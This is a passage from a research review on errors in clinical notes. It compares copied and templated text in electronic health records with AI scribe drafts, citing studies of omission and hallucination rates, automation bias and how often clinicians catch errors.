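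The 21.1% is a share of patients, not notes. Among people who had read only one note in the past year, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. The 9.9% is the survey's closest figure to an error rate per note, and it is far below the 90% in the study with actors. Patients probably miss many errors, especially technical ones. Those who worked in health care reported mistakes more often than other patients (30.9% against 19.4%), which fits that explanation, although they may also be quicker to call something a mistake.

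Bell and colleagues didn't check the patients' reports against the records, and some of the reports were probably disagreements with the doctor. Only 21.7% of the people invited responded, and patients who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Smaller surveys found somewhat lower rates. *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* (2022) found that 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records, and *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (2021) found that 12.4% of 210 had.

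Patients' descriptions of the errors are more informative about reuse than the percentages. One patient in recovery from addiction told Bell and colleagues that the history in the notes still described active drug use, a typical temporal error. Another said a cardiologist's notes repeatedly recorded that the patient denied symptoms the cardiologist had never asked about. Some patients said their notes listed examinations that hadn't happened, and a few directly blamed copy and paste.

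However, most of the very serious mistakes could have had any source, including copying. Of the 356 reports the researchers could classify, 27.5% concerned a diagnosis, 23.9% the medical history and 14.0% medications or allergies. In 23 cases, patients said their notes contained another person's information. Patients usually can't tell whether doctors have been copying a wrong diagnosis for years or one doctor typed it once.

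Rates of disagreement are much higher when records are compared with what patients write down before a visit. The University of Michigan's *Fuzzy records* (2017) describes a study of 162 eye-clinic patients who ticked their symptoms on a paper questionnaire. Their electronic charts didn't match the questionnaire for blurry vision roughly a third of the time, and for glare 48% of the time. Some patients may not have mentioned glare to the doctor, so a note could record the visit accurately and still omit a symptom.

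### What went wrong on paper

Paper notes give a rough idea of what doctors get wrong without copy-paste or automatic templates. Healthcare IT News' *Doctors make more note-taking mistakes with EHRs than paper records* reports on a study at Beaumont Hospital in Michigan, which moved from paper to an electronic record in 2012. The researchers examined 500 initial progress notes from before and after the change, for patients with any of five conditions whose physical signs don't vary, including permanent atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and lower limb amputation. A note that describes normal pulses in both feet of a patient who has lost a leg must be wrong, so such errors can be identified without having watched the examination.

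Becker's Hospital Review's *Documentation in paper records more accurate than in EHRs, study finds* reports inaccurate findings in 24.4% of electronic notes and 4.4% of paper notes. But paper notes were much more likely to omit findings (41.2% against 17.6%). Adding the two rates gives 45.6% for paper notes and 42.0% for electronic notes, although some notes may have had both problems. The electronic record seems to have replaced many omissions with false statements.

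Templates would have that effect. A doctor writing by hand who doesn't examine the legs will probably write nothing about them, whereas a template inserts "normal" unless the doctor changes it. But other things changed at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of templates. The hospital's doctors were also new to the system and may have become more accurate with practice.

Older research also suggests that omissions don't depend on copying. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review from 2009, compared medical records with more direct evidence of what clinicians did. In a study that used direct observation, records included a median of 60% of the services that clinicians had provided. In another, based on audio recordings, the median was 83%. False entries were less common. The records correctly left out a median of 90% of the services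 that clinicians hadn't provided in the first study, and 97% in the second. The gaps were largest for conversation. In one of the studies, records included only 31% of the advice on stopping smoking and 29% of the alcohol counselling, but 83% of blood pressure measurements.

Clinicians at a hospital that used paper records, where they could not copy and paste electronically, left out basic safety information. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* (2026) found that of 83 patients with an allergy entry on their drug chart, only 21 also had one in their clinical notes.

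So if Dr Lind's April note leaves out Marsh's dizziness, there is little reason to blame copying, since she might have left it out of a handwritten note too. Copying is a much better explanation if the note still lists lisinopril. To make that mistake while typing, she would have to misremember what he had just told her, but with copied text she only has to overlook a line. If the note records an abdominal examination that she never did, a template is the most likely cause, although doctors also recorded inaccurate findings in 4.4% of paper notes.

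Commission errors in the plan are harder to trace to reused text. The statement about quetiapine could have been carried over from an earlier note, or the resident may have been wrong about what the patient was getting. None of these studies measured how many errors reuse adds to a note. A reviewer could estimate this by checking all the text in a set of notes and comparing false statements per thousand characters in copied, templated and typed text. That estimate would still leave out omissions, which don't belong to any particular piece of text.

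## Why do clinicians keep copying text they know may be wrong?

Most clinicians who copy text know that it brings errors into their notes, but most would still rather keep the tool. They are short of time, and copying keeps a long history in one place. American payment rules also rewarded full notes for decades. If a copied statement is wrong, the consequences usually come later and often fall on someone else.

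### What clinicians say about it

*Exploring Provider Perceptions and Attitudes toward Copy–Paste and Copy–Forward in Clinical Documentation* (Hudkins, Gold and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students, trainees and faculty at Oregon Health & Science University. Of 913 respondents, 82% used copy-paste and 52% used copy-forward. While 86% believed these tools made them more efficient, 59% to 70% thought copy-paste made errors worse, depending on the type of error, and 69% to 76% thought the same of copy-forward. Even using the 59% figure, at least 45% of respondents must have believed both that the tools made them more efficient and that copy-paste made errors worse. At most 28% of the people invited replied, so the survey may overrepresent those with strong opinions.

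Nine in ten respondents accepted copy-paste from their own notes, but only 61% accepted it from someone else's.

Physicians elsewhere held similar views in the 2000s. At two affiliated academic medical centres, 226 of the 253 physicians who wrote electronic inpatient notes copied and pasted text. Although 71% said outdated information was more common in notes with copied text, only 24% thought copying led to mistakes in patient care, and 80% wanted to keep copying. They seem to have seen the errors much more as flaws in the notes than as dangers to patients.

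Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students in Oregon for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, all volunteers from an earlier survey there. All 22 said copying can introduce errors, and some admitted forgetting to update text they had copied. One trainee said "the only way to function really, is to be copy and pasting". A faculty member called the tools "a survival mechanism", and many interviewees called them a "necessary evil".

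The researchers call this discomfort moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own standards, though some interviewees may have felt only mild guilt. The university was discussing whether to restrict or ban copying at the time, which gave users a reason to stress how much they needed it. Only two of the 22 interviewees were residents or fellows, although residents wrote most of the long, heavily copied notes in the university's intensive care unit.

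### Does copying save time?

One faculty member told Corby and colleagues that being busier meant copying more. The intensive care logs partly support this. On busy days, the copied share of residents' notes was only slightly higher, but the notes tended to be longer, so residents copied more text overall. The share may have changed so little because residents are always under pressure, or because they keep up a habit they learned on busy days. Grattan and colleagues suggest that overloaded doctors use copied and templated text to avoid the hard work of pulling the information together, which leaves that work to the next reader.

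The largest study of note-writing methods and time is by Rotenstein, Apathy and colleagues, in *Physician Note Composition Patterns and Time on the EHR Across Specialty Types*. They sorted 215,207 US physicians who saw outpatients in 2020 and 2021 into six groups, according to where the text in their notes came from. Four of the groups relied mainly on one method:

| Main source of text | Minutes on notes per visit | Difference from templates after adjustment |
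|---|---|---|
| Dictation or transcription | 4.7 | 1.3 minutes less |
| Templates | 7.7 | – |
| Copying | 13.4 | 2.4 minutes more |
| Typing | 14.0 | 7.4 minutes more |

Physicians who mostly copied spent almost as long on their notes as those who mostly typed. After adjustment for note length, specialty, number of visits and other factors, the copiers were about five minutes faster. Note length probably explains much of the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted results, because the copiers' notes averaged 6,775 characters and the typists' 3,434. Copying seems to be quicker than typing for a note of a given length, but copiers lose most of the time saved by writing longer notes.

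Copying looks slow compared with templates or dictation, so the 86% who said it made them efficient may have been comparing it with retyping everything. Rotenstein and colleagues could not show that the method caused the difference, since physicians who are good with the software may choose quicker methods.

The measurements are also a poor measure of how carefully doctors check what they paste. Epic stops counting time after five seconds without activity, so a doctor who reads a pasted paragraph carefully without touching the mouse or keyboard may add only a few seconds to the total. Some doctors who copied text may have been faster than those who typed because they didn't check it, but these data can't show how many.

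Typing seems to be the slow part of writing notes. In *I had not time to make it shorter*, physicians who reduced their time on notes did so mainly by typing 27.3% less and using 21.1% more text from other members of the care team.

### The case for copying

Suppose Daniel Marsh had been ill for ten years, with two heart operations and a long series of scans. If Dr Lind retyped that history at every visit, she would probably leave something out and might get a number wrong. Pasting in the radiologist's report keeps its exact wording. Some of the Oregon interviewees made this point about radiology reports.

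Copying also helps a team follow a patient from day to day. A nurse practitioner or other non-physician clinician told Corby and colleagues that copy-forward was "the backbone" of inpatient notes. A doctor who takes over at night can find the whole story in the latest note, and today's author can use yesterday's problem list to avoid forgetting a problem. In the Michigan comparison, paper notes omitted findings more than twice as often as electronic ones, so a ban on copying could remove some outdated statements but add omissions. Clinicians would also have less time for patients if they had to retype the text.

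This is a good argument for copying text and then checking it, but a much weaker one for copying without checking. The interviewees said they lacked the time to review and edit.

The pattern of use fits the argument fairly well. In the Oregon survey, 68% of respondents used copy-forward on inpatient services with primary responsibility for the patient, compared with 14% in emergency departments, where doctors often have no earlier note of their own to carry forward. Continuity can't be the whole explanation, though, because primary care doctors may follow the same patients for years, yet fewer than 3% were in the group that mostly copied, compared with 24.2% of medical specialists. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that specialists copy to keep a running series of test results and to explain their reasoning to colleagues.

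### Payment for fuller notes

From 1995, payment for a visit in the United States depended on how many elements, or "bullet points", the note contained, according to *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article for neurologists. *The Electronic Medical Record and Fraudulent Billing* (Hoffer, 2023) describes a possible result, a neurosurgeon's note on a patient with sciatica whom Hoffer had referred. The note recorded a long history and normal eye and rectal examinations, but the patient said the surgeon had lifted his legs, tapped his knees and looked at the scan.

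CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, acknowledged in its *Clinician Letter Reducing Burden Documentation and Coding Reform* (2018) that, to be paid properly, clinicians had to perform and record activity that might be "of only marginal relevance to the visit". In January 2021, it stopped requiring a documented history and examination as a basis for payment for outpatient visits.

If payment had been the main reason for long notes, notes should have become shorter after the coding changes. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,392 physicians in four specialties. A year after the changes, they spent 7 to 16 seconds less on documentation per visit, but that time had already been falling. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues,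 2023), Epic's study of 1.7 billion notes, found that the average note got longer, although about 40% of clinicians shortened theirs. Within organisations, copying and note length rose or fell together.

Old rules can survive in templates and in the advice of billing staff. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an ethnographic study, an attending surgeon described building note templates to meet every financial and legal requirement, including a separate entry for the skin examination, which would otherwise not count. The study also quotes a complaint that the hospital's coders, who turn notes into bills, insisted on surgical details that the surgeon was fairly sure no rule required.

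Payment rules explain lists of normal findings better than copied paragraphs. *Following the money*, a study of copied text about lifestyle counselling, found no evidence that clinicians used it to raise their charges. Clinicians also copy in countries with different payment systems. *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives on the usability* (Lloyd, Long and colleagues, 2023) quotes an Australian hospital doctor who wrote that junior and senior staff cut and paste, so that "often wrong information is perpetuated". Among clinicians using Epic in 2019, automated text made up 77.5% of notes in the United States and 60.8% elsewhere. Billing may account for part of that gap, but most of the text was automated in both groups.

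### Errors that surface later

Retyping Marsh's drug list would take Dr Lind several minutes. Copying it with the lisinopril left in has no immediate consequences for her, and she may never hear about the mistake. Hoffer discovered the error in the neurosurgeon's note only by asking the patient at his next visit, and the account gives no sign that the surgeon ever found out.

This delay could explain why so many physicians in the older survey saw outdated text and so few saw mistakes in care. They may have been right that the errors seldom did harm, but they had little way of knowing. None of these studies tested whether clinicians would copy less, or check more, if they heard about their errors sooner.

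### Why it is hard to check good prose

Even a doctor who wants to check a note can miss a lot. If the note says that Marsh takes lisinopril every day, that sentence may remind Dr Lind of his cough, and she only has to recognise that the two don't fit. But nothing on the page reminds her of his dizziness if the note leaves it out, so she has to recall the visit and compare it with the text. People can hold only about four chunks of information in mind at once, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

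Fluent writing gives the clinician few signs that something may be wrong. A clumsy phrase or a gap in a hurried note can make a reader stop and look again. But copied text has often been edited several times, and a language model writes smooth sentences whether or not they are true. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes people trust AI too much, but found no study that had tested this directly.

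Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, and later researchers found it among doctors using software that advises them. A related problem is complacency, which means watching a system less closely because it has usually been right. Dratsch and colleagues showed how strong automation bias can be in an experiment that Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

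The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with far more errors than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers. So the experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

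In an experiment closer to the problem of omissions, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. They seem to have taken the missing prompt as a sign that nothing was there. A symptom missing from a note might have the same effect, though the study was small and had an unusually high number of errors.

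In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert. If that also holds for notes, an incorrect AI draft could mislead a reader about as much as a colleague's incorrect paragraph.

A radiologist reading a mammogram can look at the image again, whereas Dr Lind can revisit her conversation with Marsh only by opening the recording or transcript. But unlike the radiologist, she took part in what the draft describes, so she already has her own view of what happened before she reads it.

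### When software writes the draft

Only some of these causes are likely to apply to AI drafts. This is an inference from copied text and other kinds of AI advice, and data on real drafts could prove it wrong.

Time pressure will probably remain. An AI scribe removes much of the typing, which is the slow part, but the doctor still has to read the draft, and a busy doctor can cut that short without anyone noticing. If the clinic uses the saved minutes to book more patients, doctors will be as rushed as before. The delay between an error and its consequences also stays the same. An invented "reports no chest pain" causes Dr Lind no trouble on the day she signs it.

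The reward for full notes matters less than it used to, but filling a note now takes almost no effort. The length of the drafts will depend a good deal on how vendors and hospitals set up the software.

Of the reasons for copying, AI drafting most changes the need to carry a history forward. A recording of today's visit doesn't contain last month's drug list unless someone reads it aloud, so a draft made only from the recording should have fewer temporal errors. But a doctor who wants ten years of history in the note may still paste it in. Software that also reads the chart could repeat old errors in new words, which would be harder to spot than ordinary copying because a search for matching text would miss them.

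With an AI draft, Dr Lind also loses some knowledge of where the text came from. When she copies a paragraph, she has chosen it and often written it herself, so she may remember which parts need updating. Every sentence in an AI draft is new to her, and an invented one looks like the rest. Some Oregon clinicians felt uneasy about copying, which may have made them reread what they pasted. They may feel less uneasy about a draft from a tool their hospital bought.

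If this is right, clinicians would correct false statements in AI drafts more often than they add missing facts. Studies that measure how often they catch each kind of error can test this. Complacency would also make them check less closely after months of mostly accurate drafts, unless they learn from experience where the software tends to make mistakes.

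## What errors do AI drafts contain?

The most common errors in AI drafts are omissions. Drafts also contain invented facts, which are usually less common but more likely to be dangerous. Estimates of the share of drafts with at least one error range from about a third to nearly all, and differences in counting method alone can produce that whole range.

### What physicians noticed in their own drafts

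*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in summer 2024. Thirty-one physicians, mostly in family and internal medicine, volunteered to use an AI scribe. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They reported four kinds of error and scored each from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (a risk of serious and imminent harm if uncorrected).

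The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and bias in 1.1%. They also found "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, meaning things somebody said that the software got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. About 32% of drafts had at least one of these problems.

Most of the errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician scored 4 or 5. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out what the patient had said about weight loss and fatigue. Hallucinations were more often serious than omissions, with 9 of 41 scoring 4 or 5 compared with 7 of 64.

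These rates are probably too low. The physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they probably missed some omissions. The totals also leave out errors that scored 0. One of those was advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave, which a later reader might not consider negligible. But most of the physicians rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for, and they may have been more likely to rate drafts that annoyed them, which would inflate the rates.

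The vendor also supplied edit rates for 960 of the drafts. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 drafts (14.9%) untouched. Average edit rates for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians may have left a draft untouched because they read it and found it correct, or because they didn't read it.

A high edit rate is just as hard to interpret. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in 21 drafts, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. The vendor's measure counts added words as edits, so the specialists may have been adding examination findings that the software could not have picked up from the audio. They may also just have disliked the drafts' style.

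### Tests with scripted visits

Scripted visits let researchers rely less on memory when checking AI drafts, because they already know what was said. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real clinic visits into scripts. Medical residents played the doctor and researchers played the patient while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted the note. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors, about three per draft, and 70% of the drafts had at least one.

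Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's. A doctor who has learned which errors one product tends to make may therefore need to learn again after switching to another.

A British team tested seven AI scribes on eight consultations played by actors and compared the drafts with checked transcripts (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*). Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. One draft recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. For a prostate problem, four scribes suggested a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed.

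Four doctors rated the severity of each error on a five-grade scale. They put 18.8% of the hallucinations and 5.3% of the omissions in the two most serious grades. Omissions still made up 60% of the serious errors because they were much more common than hallucinations.

Draper and colleagues also noticed that each product's notes were about the same length whether the consultation lasted 5 minutes or 11. A fixed length would force the software to omit more details from the note for a longer visit. This can't fully explain the errors, because longer notes did not have significantly fewer of them.

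### What Ontario's auditor found

In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario criticised how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors to buy. According to the audit report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and asked medical professionals to assess the resulting notes.

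Nine of the 20 products added false information, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the finding "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six missed them in both. These are counts of products, not of notes, and two recordings are too few to show how often any one product makes mistakes.

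Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, and a product could get zero for it and still win approval. The vendors also produced their notes unsupervised. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, so the products may do worse in a clinic.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors happened in testing, not "in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objected that the tests covered products from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Falk is right that the software has changed since then, but his point about review is weaker because Ontario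 did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

Ontario's health ministry had also funded an evaluation with more favourable results. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played four standard consultations to six products and rated all of their notes good to excellent, though no product was consistently free of errors. The two results are compatible because a clear and well-organised note can still name the wrong drug.

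### AI scribes against human note-takers

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration tested whether people would write better notes than AI scribes from the same recordings. They gave audio of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The raters used a ten-item version of the PDQI-9, with total scores from 10 to 50, that included freedom from hallucination and from bias.

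The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports significant differences in three:

| Simulated visit | Clinicians' notes | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 |

In the noisy back pain case, the AI drafts averaged about 2 out of 5 per item. Some products may have failed almost completely while others performed adequately, but the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for individual vendors. Across all five cases, the AI drafts lost the most points for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (1.0 to 1.2 per item), according to HealthDay (2026). The gap in thoroughness is consistent with the omissions counted in other studies.

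The clinicians had an easier job than usual because they had no patient in front of them and no others waiting. Like the software, they worked only from the recording. A doctor who has examined the patient knows more than the recording contains, but may have only a few minutes to write the note. Taylor Anderson, who led a separate study of five AI scribes, pointed out to Federal Practitioner that Reddy's team had not looked at AI drafts after a clinician had edited them, which is the version that goes into the chart.

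### How Fox counted errors in 565 notes

The most detailed list of errors comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to find them. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and got 565 notes, because one product wrote two versions of each note. The consultations, none of which involved real patients, were 57 recorded British consultations with actors, 45 simulated American clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote.

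Claude Opus 5, an AI model, first searched every note for errors in twelve separate passes. Eleven of these "discovery passes" each covered one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth covered anything else. The model found 13,678 possible errors and discarded those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898.

Each possible error then went to an adversarial panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, which is from a different developer. Both read the whole note and the whole transcript, and were told to reject the possible error if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, a third model decided. The panel upheld 618 findings, about one in ten, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one verified failure. Different passes often found the same mistake, so the 618 findings probably represent about 265 distinct errors.

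Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 findings that the panel had upheld, and a clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 in a second sample. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. Either the panel rejects many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

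Fox and colleagues did the study at their company, Composo, which sells evaluation tools. They tested none of their own products, and they published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the work. Composo still stands to gain if hospitals worry about errors in AI drafts.

### What the three products got wrong

Wrong information made up 33.5% of the upheld findings, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. The largest group concerned allergies and medication. One note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor specified. Another replaced a patient's ibuprofen for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which might lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

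The products also tended to fill gaps with guesses. When a name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. When a patient said the pain had started yesterday, a note gave a calendar date. None of the products had access to a patient record, which would have supplied the name and perhaps the date of the visit. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%.

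One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one case, the doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice. All 53 findings of this kind came from that product, in both of its note formats, so the format may be the cause.

Most of these notes date from August 2026 and the rest from June. They partly address Falk's objection to the Ontario audit, because the newer products still invented facts and recorded the wrong drugs. They don't show whether such errors have become rarer, because nobody has run the 2024 products through the same test.

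### The same notes under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on the strictness of the review. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, again with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject everything it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even something minor.

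The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The share also depended on which model checked the notes. GPT-5.5, used alone with the strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the same notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

None of these figures is the true error rate. Two doctors could agree on every word of a transcript and still disagree about whether a missing detail needs correcting, and the instruction determines the answer beforehand. In this sample, the lenient reviewer kept every finding the panel upheld and added 889 more, so the two standards differed only in how many findings they accepted.

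Strictness also affects which kinds of error seem most common. The panel upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A possible fabrication can be checked against the transcript, whereas an omission counts only if the missing fact belonged in the note. When the researchers had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions, it attributed ten of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy section might well call it missing even if it appears further down.

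### Why the published rates can't be ranked

The main results look comparable only if one ignores how the researchers got them:

| Study | Who judged the errors | Drafts with an error | Omissions as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians, from memory | 32% | 45% |
| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had read the script aloud | 70% | 69% |
| Fox and colleagues, strict panel | AI models told to reject | 31.3% | 23.1% |
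| Fox and colleagues, lenient review of a sample | An AI model told to keep minor errors | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Fox's strict and lenient figures for the same three products lie on either side of Biro's 70%, so the 70% doesn't show that Biro's two products were worse. The residents in Biro's study had also just read the script aloud, had only 44 drafts to check and used their own judgement of what mattered.

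Similar figures from different studies can also be misleading. Taylor's 32% and Fox's 31.3% are almost identical, but one comes from busy doctors remembering a visit and the other from AI models debating a transcript. With a slightly more lenient instruction, the figures would no longer match. Fox and colleagues compare their omission rate, 15.4% of notes, with Taylor's 18%, and treat the similarity as consistency rather than confirmation.

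The choice of consultations also affects the error rate. In Fox's study, 43.4% of notes on the British recordings had a verified failure, compared with 13.5% of notes on a small set of scenarios that one of its authors wrote. A vendor could get a lower rate just by testing on easier conversations.

Changing the definition of a hallucination can also change the measured error rate. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which the share of content marked as hallucinated fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the researchers accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. If Dr Lind's draft said that Marsh had "no acute distress" because he had chatted cheerfully throughout, one reviewer would call that a hallucination and another would call it a fair summary.

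Quality ratings such as Reddy's have the same problem. Fox and colleagues also cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters scored each note on the PDQI-9. The two raters' scores had a correlation of just 0.07. Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the same people apply the same standard to every product. A hospital choosing between two scribes would learn more from testing both on its own recordings than from comparing their vendors' published rates.

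### How these errors differ from those in copied text

Omissions are common in both copied text and AI drafts. They made up 61% of the errors in the Oregon intensive care notes, and human reviewers found that they were the most common error in AI drafts too. The causes partly differ, since an AI scribe can leave out something the patient said clearly into the microphone.

Outdated statements mostly come from copying. Fox's products had no earlier notes to draw on, so they could not have carried forward a drug the patient had stopped. Their timing errors were usually made-up dates. Taylor's physicians reported one draft that confused a drug the patient had stopped years ago with one stopped the day before, but that error came from the conversation, not from an old note.

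AI scribes, like templates, can record examinations that never took place. In notes on telephone calls, two of Fox's products presented the patient's own description as the doctor's observation. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still described the rash under "physical examination". This error may be harder to spot than a template's "abdomen soft", because the details are specific and came from the patient.

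Copied plans tend to be out of date, while AI drafts tend to record pending steps or decisions as settled. A copied plan in the Oregon note listed the team as stopping dobutamine when the patient was already back on it. One of Fox's notes recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to book it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

The software can also miss when a clinician changes their mind. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two products recorded the thumb splint as applied. All 11 findings of this kind came from that single consultation, so nobody knows how common the problem is. But doctors often think aloud. If Dr Lind had said "let's stop the furosemide, no, let's halve it", the draft might say that she had stopped it, and a pharmacist reading the note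 could not tell from the wording that this was wrong.

Invented facts are the clearest difference between AI drafts and copied notes, although the doctors whom actors secretly recorded also added false findings to their notes. A copied error usually comes from an earlier note, so a suspicious reader can trace it and see when it stopped being true. If an AI scribe invents an allergy, there is no earlier note to trace, so the reader can disprove it only by checking the recording or transcript or asking the patient.

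None of these studies compares AI drafts with copied notes about the same visits. Reddy's clinicians worked only from recordings, so they had no earlier note to copy. Nor did the specialists in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, an evaluation by people with ties to the vendor Suki, in which they wrote new notes from recordings of 97 real visits. Fox and colleagues report that in this evaluation, 31% of the AI drafts and 20% of the physicians' notes contained hallucinations. Twenty percent is high for experts writing with care, but some of their hallucinations may have been reasonable inferences that the raters marked as unsupported.

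*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, comes closest to comparing AI drafts with everyday notes. Raters scored 18 pairs of notes, each with the clinician's own note and an AI draft for the same appointment. The AI drafts scored slightly higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40), the opposite of Reddy's result. They scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Some of the clinicians may have copied text from earlier notes, but the scores don't separate copied text from typed text. Eighteen pairs are also too few to tell whether the small difference in accuracy is real.

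## Do clinicians catch errors in drafts they did not write?

Clinicians catch some of the errors in drafts but miss many, including dangerous ones. In the most direct experiment so far, primary care physicians corrected only about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. Physicians who reviewed transcripts of their own dictation did somewhat better, removing about half of the errors that could have affected a patient's care. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors doctors catch in AI-drafted notes about patients they have just seen.

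A catch rate is harder to measure than an error rate. Researchers need the draft, the signed version and a reference standard, because doctors can't report errors they overlooked. The physicians in the University of California, Davis, pilot listed the errors they noticed in their AI drafts, so their lists can't show how many they missed.

### Dictated notes, checked twice

At some hospitals, speech-recognition software transcribed a doctor's dictated note, and a professional transcriptionist corrected the text against the recording and returned it to the doctor to review and sign. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated this way in 2016. They made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted the differences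 between it and the note at every stage.

| Stage | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 21 | 17 |

The raw text had 7.4 errors per 100 words. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, directly or through something like a billing mistake. Transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. Physicians then removed 29% of the remaining errors and 49% of the clinically significant ones. These are net figures, so a physician who fixed two errors and introduced one would count as having removed one.

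The comparison is unfair to the physicians. The transcriptionists were trained listeners who had the recording, and many of the errors they fixed were obvious, such as "cereal" for "serial". The physicians saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. Even the researchers' annotators, whose whole job was to find errors, overlooked some. When two of them marked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the missed errors were small changes to ordinary words.

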